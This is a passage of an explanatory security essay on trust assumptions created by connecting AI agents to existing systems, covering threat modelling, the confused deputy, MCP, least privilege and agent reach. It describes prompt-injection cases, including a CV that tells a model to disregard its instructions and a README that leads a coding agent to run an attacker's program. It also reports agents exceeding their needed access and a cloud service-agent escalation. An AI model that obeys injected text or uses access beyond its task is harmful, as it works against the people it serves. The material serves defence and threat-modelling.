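# Trust assumptions created by adding AI agents to existing systems: finding, reviewing and limiting them

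## What a trust assumption is and how an agent adds new ones

A trust assumption is a belief about how a person, program or text will behave, on which the security of a system depends. Every computer system has some. A payroll program that reads salaries from a file depends on only the personnel department being able to edit that file, and a web shop depends on its payment company to report truthfully which customers have paid. Engineers write some of these assumptions down, but many go unwritten because nobody had reason to doubt them, and a later change elsewhere can make them false.

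Adding an AI agent is a change of this sort. An agent is a program in which a language model (software that continues text) chooses an action, carries it out through tools, reads the result and repeats. A company can connect an agent to a system that has run safely for years and, without changing any of the old code, give strangers a way to trigger actions inside it. Most of the terms for explaining how this happens predate language models, and one of the clearest accounts of the problem concerns a compiler in the 1970s.

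### Boundaries, accounts and permissions

A trust boundary is a place where data or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust, such as the point where a public web form sends its contents to a company's server. In *Threat Modeling*, a 2006 Microsoft article, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues call the boundary perhaps the most subjective element in a description of a system, because trust depends on the matter at hand. People who trust a dentist with their teeth, for example, would probably not let the same dentist change their spark plugs. But they are firm that an attacker on the far side of a boundary can send anything and doesn't have to use the software the designers had in mind.

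Behind the boundary, permissions limit what each party can do, and most systems attach permissions to accounts. A person logs in with a personal account, while a program that runs unattended usually has a service account, which is a login with its own permissions. The University of Tennessee's *Service Accounts* describes these accounts as a way for automated processes to use other systems without a user stepping in.

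The standard principle for assigning permissions to an account is least privilege, which gives each program or person only the permissions its task needs. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, point out that this requires granting access to as few resources as possible and to as few holders as possible. Accounts meet the second requirement poorly because they don't distinguish between the programs running under them. An operating system that keeps a list of permitted accounts for each file checks which account a program runs under, but not which program it is or what it is doing. Administrators sometimes create an account for a single program, but any other program they later start under that account gets the same permissions, whatever its task.

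Miller and colleagues call this kind of permission ambient authority, meaning authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The authority comes from the account the program runs under, not from the request. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens whenever a worthy person walks up. To open a file on Unix, a program passes the file's name but no credential, and the operating system checks the program's account to decide whether to allow the request. This is convenient, but the program has no way to state on whose behalf it is opening the file.

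### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In 1988 the systems designer Norm Hardy published *The Confused Deputy*, which tells what he called a nearly true story about the harm this can do. The events had taken place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Customers could run it and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff later had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and store them in a file in SYSX, so they gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to files in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing file. A customer learned the billing file's name and supplied it as the place for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler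 had a license to write in SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

Nothing had malfunctioned. The customer had no right to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and the customer could use that right just by typing the file's name. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy, meaning a program that is induced to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. The compiler held permissions from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence from the staff. It was supposed to use the customer's permissions for the debugging output and the licence for the statistics, but it had no way to specify which permissions to use for each.

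Hardy considers several obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler cannot refuse to write outside the customer's directory, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It also cannot refuse to write anywhere in SYSX, because someone with proper access might want output there. Blocking the billing file by name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have to update the list for each new one. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A customer would give the compiler a token for the output file, and a customer with no right to the billing file would have no token for it.

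Hardy's explanation of when the code went wrong is the most useful passage for anyone who extends an existing system. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was written. It became wrong when the staff added the licence, and to notice this they would have had to check every case where the compiler wrote a file. Before then, a customer who typed the name of the billing file would have received an error, so Tymshare could ignore what names its customers typed. Afterwards, the bills were safe only if no customer typed that name, which was a trust assumption that nobody at Tymshare had decided to make.

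### Threat models and STRIDE

Security engineers try to catch such changes with a threat model, a written account of what a system is, what can go wrong with it and what its owners will do about that. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) organises the work around four questions and explains their exact wording. The answer to "What are we working on?" is a description, often a sketch on a whiteboard. *How do we model threats?*, developer guidance from the payment network Stellar, adds that this description should mark where systems and processes make trust assumptions about one another. "What can go wrong?" is worded plainly so that people who don't know security jargon can contribute. A team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" by reducing a risk, eliminating it, accepting it or transferring it to someone else. The last question, "Did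 we do a good job?", covers whether the exercise found and fixed anything and whether it was worth the time.

Systems are usually sketched as a data flow diagram, with a circle for each process (a running program), parallel lines for each data store (a file or database), a rectangle for each outside party, and arrows for the data that moves between them. Threat modellers add dotted lines for trust boundaries. Hernan and colleagues give some rules for spotting a bad diagram, including that every data store needs a writer and a reader, and that data can't move from a person to a data store without passing through a process. In their worked example, a made-up firm collects files from its sales force in a central database, and the first diagram shows no one reading that database because the customer had never mentioned any readers. Those readers have access to the accounts, so they matter even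 though a designer might call them out of scope.

Reviewers check each element of the diagram for threats, and can use STRIDE, a list of six threat categories, to help find them. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) drew up the list for product teams at Microsoft. Hernan and colleagues later matched each category to the security property it violates and the elements it affects.

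| Category | What happens | Property violated | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes for another user or program | Authentication | Processes, outside parties |
| Tampering | Someone changes data without permission | Integrity | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Repudiation | Someone acts and can later deny it | Non-repudiation | Processes, outside parties |
| Information disclosure | Someone reads data meant for others | Confidentiality | Processes, data stores, data flows |
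| Denial of service | Someone makes the system unusable | Availability | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains permissions they should not have | Authorisation | Processes |

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges that the STRIDE categories overlap, since an attacker who gains extra privileges can go on to tamper with data. The overlap matters little because the list is meant to remind reviewers what to look for, though that doesn't show how many threats they find with it.

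STRIDE does cover the problem with Hardy's compiler. Under elevation of privilege, Kohnfelder and Garg describe a server that fails to take on its client's identity and so performs privileged operations for an unauthorised user. A reviewer who knows the method can therefore find a confused deputy if the diagram shows the request's path. Such paths tend to appear when people connect systems. Hernan and colleagues observe that threats often emerge only then, because connecting systems violates assumptions made about each part in isolation. Their example is a system that was not designed for the internet but is later connected to it. Agents are useful largely because they connect systems, such as mail with calendars or tickets with databases.

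### What an agent does

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, summarizes an agent's work as a loop in which it plans, selects a tool, executes it and updates the state. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a database query, an e-mail sender or another company's service. In a typical design, ordinary software sends the model a text that contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool. The model returns the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the agent has reached the goal, used up its budget or refused to continue.

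An agent reaches its tools through connectors, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for building them. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). The MCP specification divides the work between a host (the application that contains the model), clients (connectors inside the host) and servers, which offer tools, data and ready-made prompts. In *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, MCP's lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), report close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits. Downloads are only a loose measure of use, since automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but the standard is plainly widespread.

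The tools page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning the model can discover and call them based on its understanding of the context. The same page recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. The MCP specification tells developers not to trust a tool's description unless it comes from a trusted server. It also acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles, so application developers have to do so.

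The other feature is that a call does not record which passage of text led the model to make it. Since the July 2026 release, each request includes the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, and a header names the tool so that a gateway in front of the server can allow or block calls by tool name. From these fields, a gateway can determine that the agent used the e-mail tool, but not whether it did so because of an employee's request or a sentence in a stranger's message.

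That gap matters because of prompt injection, in which someone places text in an agent's input so that the model follows it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is an indirect prompt injection because the candidate neither has nor needs access to the recruiter's system.

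The title compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an old and well-understood attack in which an attacker types a database command into a form field and a carelessly written program executes it. Programmers have a complete remedy for SQL injection, the parameterised query, which keeps commands apart from data so that the database engine can never run the data. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far, including both the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV. Developers can train a model to give priority to some passages, or mark others as data. David C accepts that these measures make an attack harder, but concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy and that engineers should regard a model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

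Dehghantanha follows such an attack through the loop. A user asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. The assistant picks a project and reads its introductory file, in which an attacker has written an instruction for the AI to download and run a program. If the software puts that file into the model's input without precautions, the instruction can become part of the plan, and the agent's command-line tool then runs the attacker's program, even though the user's request was harmless and the attacker never contacted the user.

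### What changes when text selects the action

In ordinary software, a programmer decides in advance which input can cause which action. For example, a web shop might have a button that calls the order cancellation function and a box for delivery notes, which are saved in a database and printed on a label. Nothing a customer writes in the box will cancel the order. Flaws such as SQL injection let input cause actions the programmer didn't intend, but engineers recognise them as flaws and fix them. Anyone who can read the code can list the ways to cancel an order.

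An agent has no such list. Its developer chooses the tools and writes the instructions, but the model selects actions at run time based on the text it is given. If an agent can read the delivery note and use a cancellation tool, text in the note can lead it to cancel something, even though nobody wrote that connection.

A program with four kinds of input and five possible actions has twenty conceivable pairs of input and action. In ordinary code, perhaps six of those pairs exist, because a programmer wrote only six. For an agent with the same inputs and actions, a reviewer has to start from all twenty and show why some cannot occur. One more tool adds four pairs, and one more kind of input adds five. Even this count is too low, because the result of each action becomes part of the input for the next choice.

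An agent cannot call a tool it does not have, and developers can put ordinary code between the model and its tools to check each call. Models also ignore many of the instructions that attackers plant, but they don't do so every time, whereas the old code followed fixed rules. Dehghantanha therefore advises developers to treat the model as an untrusted code generator and to assume that it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

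Permissions alone do not close the gap. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together in 2026, warns that fixed permission checks often miss the context in which an agent makes a decision. In one of its scenarios, an agent that installs software updates can write almost anywhere on the company's machines. A malicious insider who does not belong to the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its own permissions allow both. Hardy's compiler at Tymshare had the same problem, but an agent is harder to review because people can borrow its authority through any sentence it reads, while they could borrow the compiler's only through the name of the output file.

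Human employees also read messages from strangers, decide what to do and sometimes fall for a trick. But an employer knows this about a clerk and can set the clerk's permissions and supervision accordingly. An agent may well run with permissions that someone chose for a program that never took instructions from a message.

### An invented support desk

In this invented example, a company runs a support desk. Customers send tickets, which are written requests for help, and staff read and answer them. Separately, a job runs every night under a service account. Its code does the same work each time, and the wording of a ticket can't change that work.

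The old arrangement is easy to defend on a data flow diagram. A ticket crosses a trust boundary when it arrives, and then a person reads it. A customer might deceive that person, a risk the company has always had to accept. The service account has permissions that no customer has, but only the nightly code uses them.

The company now adds an agent to read each ticket, look up the ticket's customer, consult the internal wiki and draft a reply. The developers run the agent under the nightly job's account because that account already exists and can read customer records.

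The new diagram adds one circle, with arrows coming in from the tickets, the customer records and the wiki, and an arrow going out to the draft. It shows the task accurately but omits everything else the account permits, and someone chose those permissions for the nightly job. The database accepts the account as it always has and cannot distinguish the agent from the job. The agent's instructions refer to "that customer", but the account has no matching limit. The arrow from the wiki also lies wholly inside the trust boundary, where Hernan and colleagues advise reviewers to spend less effort than on data arriving from outside.

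The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance also describes a support desk, where an agent sorts tickets and retrieves account information. In that example, an attacker first has to compromise a scheduling component from another supplier, and then uses the agent's broad access to reach billing and refunds. At the invented company, an attacker only has to send a ticket, as any customer can, because the ticket's text now goes to a program that has the nightly job's permissions and chooses its actions based on what it reads.

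The company now trusts something it did not trust before, even though nobody has edited the database, the wiki or the nightly job, and each would still pass every test it passed the week before.

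## Why these assumptions are left out of threat models

A threat model of the hypothetical support desk should have caught this change. A reviewer who asked "What can go wrong?" again after the company connected the agent could have found the path from a stranger's ticket to the service account. Teams often miss such paths or never go back to look, mostly for reasons that predate agents. The evidence for those reasons is uneven. A few academic studies closely examine students, one company or a handful of organisations, but most figures on agents come from firms that sell security products.

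### Assumptions that remove threats

In a STRIDE review, the list of possible threats soon becomes too long to handle. The team can shorten it by writing down assumptions. For instance, if the team assumes that no outsider can reach the database, it can drop every threat that begins with an outsider reaching the database.

In *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021) collected 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of the same system, an online service that produces documents such as invoices and payslips and delivers them by e-mail, online banking or post. Master's students made 91 of the models and wrote 602 of the assumptions, and five security experts made the rest. Van Landuyt and Joosen sorted the assumptions by their role in the analysis, how closely they depended on this system and whether they concerned only security. Participants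 used them for many purposes, but mostly to exclude threats from further analysis.

Any threat model has to exclude some threats by assumption, but this leaves a poor record. If a team lists a threat and accepts it, the entry stays in the model and a later reader can question it, but a threat the team assumes away has no entry. If the assumption later becomes false, the threats it ruled out become possible again, and nobody has a list of them. At the support desk, the assumption that only staff act on what a ticket says would have been true for years, and it would have ruled out any threat in which a ticket's wording affects the service account. Adding the agent made the assumption false, but a reviewer would notice only if they knew that somebody had once relied on it.

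Engineers have little help in recording assumptions. Van Landuyt and Joosen describe a template by Adam Shostack with fields for the impact if an assumption is wrong, whom to talk to and who is following up, but the assumption itself is free text. Microsoft's threat modelling tool also offers a free-text field, and the researchers' own tool did not yet support assumptions. They cite SecureDrop, a system whistleblowers use to send documents to news organisations, as an example of better practice. Its developers publish the main assumptions behind its security so that outsiders can examine them.

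The study's design may have encouraged exclusions. Participants had two and a half hours and worked on paper. The organisers told them to consider only four of the six STRIDE categories, and drew the trust boundary so that participants could concentrate on threats from outside. The two categories they left out included elevation of privilege, which covers the confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who shouldn't have it. The study is therefore good evidence of what people do with assumptions when time is short, but it can't show how often they would overlook a confused deputy.

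Reviewers also miss threats that nobody has excluded. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen observed 57 final-year master's students using STRIDE over three years of a course. The students found STRIDE fairly easy to learn but slow to apply, and they missed many threats. In the first two years, 41 students in ten teams analysed a digital publishing system for newspapers that had no security mechanisms yet. In the third year, 16 students analysed a similar system with login and access controls, which let the researchers check whether the earlier results held elsewhere.

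Professionals might do better than students, but the students had about fifty pages of documentation, including thirty use cases that described what the system did and for whom. Someone reviewing an agent can't get an equivalent document, because nobody decides in advance which input will lead to which action.

### Models that nobody reopens

Even a perfect threat model of the old support desk would have gone out of date the day the agent arrived, so it would have helped only if someone had revisited it. The best evidence on whether people do this comes from *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024), which is based on interviews with 13 practitioners at seven large organisations in fields such as finance, energy and transport. The interviews took place between August 2022 and February 2023, before agents became common.

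The practitioners overwhelmingly agreed that threat modelling should be continuous, but in practice teams seldom revisited or updated their models. Whether they did depended on the development team's willingness and the priorities of the product owner (the person who decides what the team works on next). Security staff had a backlog of high-risk applications already running, which left them less time for new designs. Several people liked the idea of software that would prompt a new review after a risky change, but none of the organisations had it.

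Such a prompt might not have helped the support desk anyway. A tool that watched for changes in the database or the nightly job would not have raised an alert, because nobody had changed either of them.

The records were also weak. One participant said, "The documentation we get is almost never up-to-date," and sessions often began with people correcting the diagram. Many organisations valued the discussion more than the report and kept the report short. That is reasonable if the aim is to teach developers to think about attackers, but if nobody writes down an assumption mentioned in the discussion, whoever connects an agent two years later won't know about it.

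Follow-up was mostly ad hoc and usually left to the development team. Penetration testers often found problems that the teams had never fixed. One participant thought that assuming another team would deal with something caused more trouble than inconsistent diagrams did. This is also a trust assumption, but about colleagues rather than software.

Verreydt and colleagues also heard of successes. At one organisation, threat modelling done during a purchase later prevented a specific ransomware attack, so the method can work when people use it early and act on the results. The sample probably makes general practice look better than it is. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre supplied the contacts, and the researchers told those contacts they wanted to interview people directly involved in threat modelling, so organisations that do none would not have appeared.

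Most of these organisations also preferred not to make threat modelling compulsory, because they feared teams would treat it as a formality. A review therefore tends to start when a development team asks for one. A team that connects an agent to somebody else's database may not think it is changing that database, and the database's owners may not know they have a reason to request a review.

### Methods made for AI

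Researchers have extended threat modelling to cover language models, so a company could do its threat modelling on time and with a newer method than STRIDE. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tested how much these newer methods help. They searched the literature in June 2025, narrowed 337 papers to eight and chose three methods, all from 2024. They applied each method to a system at one small or medium-sized company.

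The system reads customers' e-mails and PDF attachments and produces market reports for them. Its diagram has ten processes, three of which use a language model, seven data stores and 27 data flows. One of the three methods, the AI-as-a-Service framework, groups a system's parts into data, model, environment and process and lists STRIDE threats for each. ADMIn is organised around attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI adds AI-specific elements such as prompts to the diagram and includes software that draws on public catalogues of attacks.

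The researchers compared the results with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks that security practitioners compiled for systems built on language models. One risk, weaknesses in the numerical indexes that some systems use to look up text, did not apply. The table shows which of the other nine risks came up under each method.

| Risk on the OWASP list | AI-as-a-Service framework | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
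|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

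Excessive agency means a model can do more than its task requires, or acts without enough human checking. Supply chain vulnerabilities come from outside components, such as another company's model or software library. None of the three methods identified either risk, although the company relied on outside suppliers for its models. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues conclude that the methods cover attacks on a model's inputs and training data fairly well, but give little help when a reviewer must consider the wider system or the people in it.

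These assumptions may be left out because of how the methods divide up a system. A reviewer who works through datasets, models and inputs will look for ways to corrupt the model, but none of those headings covers what a corrupted model could do with its tools and permissions. The reviewer could correctly write "prompt injection" beside the e-mail reader and still not record what an attacker could reach through an injected instruction.

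A blank in the table is weak evidence that a method missed a risk. The researchers had no independent list of the system's flaws, so they could not tell whether a method had missed a risk or the risk was hardly present. They also used their own judgment to match findings to OWASP categories, and left a category empty when the match was unclear. Above all, they studied only one system, and methods that appeared after their search may do better. OWASP has since published a separate top ten for agents, which the Australian Signals Directorate lists among its resources.

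Seven members of the company's development team also rated the methods, but only from a report, without applying them. They gave ThreatFinderAI the highest scores throughout, and all three methods scored lowest on threats that involve people's behaviour. One member called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". To adopt such a method, the team wanted templates, short training and a link to their existing ticketing software.

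### How an agent gets past the usual reviews

These assumptions are left out partly because a data flow diagram has no symbol for an account or its permissions. The decision to run the support desk's agent under the nightly job's account therefore added no box or arrow. An administrator might have asked what a new account was for, but the developers needed nobody's permission to reuse the old one. This gap is one reason why Van Landuyt and Joosen's recommendation is useful. They argue against relying on data flow diagrams alone and would add models of attackers and of trust that change along with the system.

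Shared accounts are apparently common. Okta, which sells identity software, surveyed more than 300 security executives for *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). The report describes organisations that rely on shared credentials with broad permissions and govern their agents with policies written for people. Fewer than half of the executives could say with confidence where their agents were, what the agents could access or what they were authorised to do.

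Companies also miss these assumptions because they approve components one at a time. Suppose security staff reviewed the ticket system, the customer database, the wiki and the language model separately, and were right to approve each one. Customers can write anything in a ticket as long as a person reads it, and the wiki can hold frank internal notes as long as only employees see them. But the agent reads both and drafts replies to customers, and none of the four reviews covered that combination. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance calls component-level analysis insufficient for agents because the risks often come from interactions between parts. It recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering technique in which analysts start from the losses they want to prevent and study how the parts of a system control one another.

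Agents also keep changing after review. A developer can connect another tool without changing the agent's instructions, and trust in the agent can grow even when its tools and permissions stay the same. In one of the guidance's scenarios, a company evaluates a purchasing agent's permissions only when it deploys the agent, and other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then alter contracts and approve payments.

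Illumio, a security company that sells tools for restricting access within networks, surveyed 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in ten markets about such changes. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 26% said an AI agent or tool had connected to systems without security approval. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 62% agreed they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Illumio's Raghu Nandakumara told Zorz that it is hard to define what a new agent should be allowed to do, and that nobody wants to disrupt a useful workflow. He said organisations plan to tighten the limits once they understand the agent better, but rarely do.

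Finally, it is often unclear who should notice the combination. The support desk's database, the wiki and the nightly job each have an owner, but the path from a ticket through the agent to the database crosses all their areas. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, only 15% of respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Nandakumara would make the business leader who approved the agent's use responsible for the outcome, and the head of security responsible for what it can access and how quickly someone can stop it. That would at least assign responsibility, but neither person necessarily knows which assumptions the old system depended on.

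### What the surveys show about supervision

Companies that do not monitor their agents are unlikely to find an assumption missing from their threat model before an attacker does. Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, commissioned a survey of 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents, and reports that 47% of agents are neither actively monitored nor secured. From this it estimates that 1.5 million of the three million agents at large American and British firms are "at risk of going rogue". However, 47% of three million is closer to 1.4 million, and an unmonitored agent is not necessarily dangerous.

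Zorz reports that 84% of Illumio's respondents said they could see how their AI systems access data and other systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The gap was wider in a survey of 202 IT and security leaders by Cequence Security, another vendor, and the research firm Enterprise Management Associates. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 94% trusted that their agents did not have excessive permissions, while 33% gave agents only the access they needed. The respondents all worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents (Lagonsin, 2026, *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence*).

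Each of these vendors sells a remedy for the problem it measured, and their figures can't be combined into a single rate. Gravitee's 47% is a share of agents, Illumio's 49% is a share of organisations, and "secured" and "audit" can mean many things. The gap between two answers in the same survey is more reliable than the totals, because the same people answered both questions. Nearly everyone was confident when asked a general question, but far fewer could say they had a specific control when asked about it. A threat model based on the general answer would contain a false assumption about the company's own supervision.

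None of the surveys examined threat models, so they show conditions in which people would easily overlook new trust assumptions, but not how often people did.

### Whether the problem is new

If these assumptions are left out through ordinary neglect, companies need to apply the rules they already have, but that won't be enough if agents make the rules themselves inadequate. The two explanations lead to different threat models, and a serious document supports each one.

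The Australian Signals Directorate's May 2026 guidance, written by six agencies, advises organisations to handle AI security within established frameworks and not as a separate discipline, because AI systems run on ordinary hardware and software, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other IT systems. Principles such as least privilege, layered defence and continuous monitoring therefore still apply.

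The support desk fits this view well. Its developers gave an agent far more access than its task required, against standard security advice. An account that could read only the record of the customer who sent the ticket would have removed much of the danger. The Cequence survey also supports the agencies' case. It found that only a third of organisations apply least privilege to agents, so it is hard to argue that the principle has failed for them.

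Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) disagree in *SoK: Trust-Authorization Mismatch in LLM Agent Interactions*, which surveys 87 papers according to its introduction and 81 according to its methods section. They argue that conventional access control assumes that a program will behave predictably after it logs in, so one decision about its permissions stays valid. An agent's behaviour, however, depends on what it has just read. After it reads a malicious document, it deserves less trust but keeps the same permissions.

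An agent with permission to read e-mail could use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. An administrator who follows least privilege would have to grant the permission for the summaries, and the agent could then use it for the links. Limiting the permission to certain folders or senders would help in some cases, but an administrator can't foresee every harmful use of a message that the agent has a good reason to open.

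The paper also offers a proof that no checker can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever violate a given set of permissions. Suppose such a checker existed. Take any program and input, and build an agent with instructions to ignore everything else, simulate the program on that input, and perform a forbidden deletion if and only if the program stops. Running the checker on this agent would then determine whether the program stops. Deciding this for every program and input is the halting problem, which no general procedure can solve, so the checker cannot exist.

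The proof weakens the case for fixed permissions less than Shi and colleagues suggest. It applies equally to an ordinary script that simulates the program and then deletes a file. Administrators have managed such scripts for decades by withholding permission to delete, without predicting everything the scripts might do. The proof shows that an agent's behaviour cannot be perfectly predicted, which is a reason to restrict what the agent can reach. The e-mail example is a better argument against fixed permissions, because the agent does harm while staying within its permissions.

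As a remedy, the authors propose that permission should depend on a ratio, which they call the safety margin ratio:

SMR = (T_B × T_I) / R_P

T_B stands for trust in the information the agent has taken in, T_I for trust in its current plan, and R_P for the damage the action could do. The system carries out the action if the ratio is above a high threshold, asks a person if it is between the high threshold and a low one, and refuses if it is below the low one. As an invented example, suppose the thresholds are 2 and 1 and R_P is 0.3. If both trust values are 0.9, the ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 / 0.3 = 2.7 and the action goes ahead. If the agent then reads a stranger's message and T_B drops to 0.2, the ratio falls to 0.6 and the system blocks the same action.

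The arithmetic is simple, but someone has to supply the values. Shi and colleagues themselves argue that no filter can reliably tell whether a text will divert an agent from its purpose, and a trust score based on the text's meaning would have the same problem. A score based on the text's source is more practical, since ordinary code can record that a passage came from a customer's ticket and not from an employee. It would also be cruder, because most tickets are harmless and the agent's job is to read them.

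The two sides differ less in their practical advice than their starting points suggest. The agencies recommend checking an agent's identity and authorisation at every request, lowering its trust score after unusual behaviour and requiring human approval for actions with serious consequences. They also acknowledge that controls designed for people don't always carry over to agents, and that existing catalogues of threats may miss some attacks specific to agents. They advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which suggests they don't think the established frameworks already solve the problem.

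Least privilege is the right first response to most of what went wrong at the support desk, and the surveys suggest that many companies have not yet tried it. But even with a new account that can open only one customer's record, the agent still has to read the internal wiki and draft replies to customers. With just those two permissions, a ticket could lead it to copy a confidential wiki page into a reply.

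## Finding out what the agent can reach

The developers of the invented support desk could describe their agent's task in one sentence, but none of them could have listed everything the agent could do. They had never needed such a list for the nightly job, but anyone who gains control of the agent can use every permission it has, so they need one now.

An agent's reach is all the things it can read, change or trigger, directly or through credentials and other programs, whether or not its task requires them. To find this reach, a reviewer lists the agents, finds the identity each one runs under and reads that identity's permissions from the live system. The reviewer then follows every credential, role and program those permissions give access to, until nothing new appears.

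This last step makes reach a closure, which in mathematics is a set that already contains everything its members lead to. Let R₀ be the rights the identity holds. The reviewer adds whatever those rights make available and calls the larger set R₁, does the same to R₁, and stops when a round adds nothing. The final set is the reach, and subtracting what the task needs leaves the excess reach:

excess reach = reach − need

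Suppose an agent can run commands and has permission to read one shared folder. A script in the folder contains a database password, so R₁ includes that database login. The login can edit a table of suppliers' bank details, so R₂ includes changing them. A billing program pays whatever account is listed in the table, so R₃ includes sending the company's payments to a stranger, even though the agent's own permission list still contains only the shared folder.

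### Listing the agents and their identities

A company's own list of agents will be incomplete if employees can connect agents without asking, and about a quarter of the respondents in Illumio's survey said employees had done so. A reviewer can also take each service that an agent might use, such as the mail system or the customer database, and look up which outside applications and accounts have access to it.

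The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends keeping a registry of trusted agents and periodically comparing it with the agents actually running. It also advises refusing access to any agent or cryptographic key not in the registry. This can also help the company find out who owns an unlisted agent, because the owner will probably come forward when it stops working.

Some platforms list some of an organization's agents. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes a page that shows the identity of each agent deployed in a project. Software can read this identity from the effectiveIdentity field, which contains either the agent's own identity or the name of the service account it uses. But agents on employees' laptops and chatbots hosted by other companies won't appear on the page.

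### Permissions that nobody chose

The design document is a poor guide to an agent's permissions, especially when the platform chose the agent's account. The best-studied case is Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service for building and running AI systems. It relies on service agents, which are service accounts that Google creates and manages so that its services can work inside a customer's project. Despite the name, they are not AI agents.

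Shparaga and Hasson (2026), in *Double Agent*, examined the service agent, an account that Vertex AI attached by default to customers' AI agents. They started as a user who could update an AI agent's code but had few other rights. They hid a remote-control program inside a currency conversion tool, then called the tool. The program ran on the machine hosting the AI agent and requested the service agent's access token from the metadata service, an internal address. With that token they could read all the chat sessions and agents' stored memories, along with files in the project's storage.

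Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks gained access to the same account by deploying a malicious agent. Unit 42's *Double Agents* reports that the account could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. It could also download private software images belonging to Google, which ordinary customer accounts could not open.

Both teams' work shows how much an agent could reach before its developer had granted it any access. A currency converter does not need a company's stored files, so almost all of this access was unnecessary. Both teams needed permission to deploy an agent or change its code, so their work does not show that a stranger could achieve the same by sending the agent a message.

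Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the services were "working as intended". After hearing from Unit 42, it revised its documentation and suggested that customers supply their own service account with only the permissions the agent requires. Google Cloud's *Set up the environment* now recommends a separate identity for each agent, but agents still use the default service agent unless the developer changes this. The default service agent appears on the permissions page only if an administrator ticks a box to include roles that Google provided.

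The name of an account's role doesn't fully show what the account can do, because a Google access token also has scopes, which limit the services it works with. An action needs both a permission and a matching scope. Unit 42 found scopes that covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but by default the account lacked the permissions to use them. Shparaga and Hasson found the opposite in another Vertex AI feature, which runs large computations on groups of machines. The account's role included permission to obtain tokens for other service accounts, but the token's scopes blocked this. The token could still read and write stored data, and a user with a read-only role could obtain the token by opening a command line from a link on the administration page.

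A reviewer who reads only the permissions or only the scopes will therefore overstate the reach. A permission or scope that lacks its counterpart is still worth recording, because the counterpart can be added later. For example, if an administrator grants the agent's account access to mailboxes for some other purpose, broad scopes that previously had no effect will let the agent open those mailboxes.

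### Following the credentials out of the company

In August 2025 an intruder stole data from many companies through Drift, Salesloft's AI chatbot for sales enquiries. Drift used OAuth tokens to connect to its customers' Salesforce systems, which hold sales and support records. An OAuth token lets one application use another service without logging in with a password each time.

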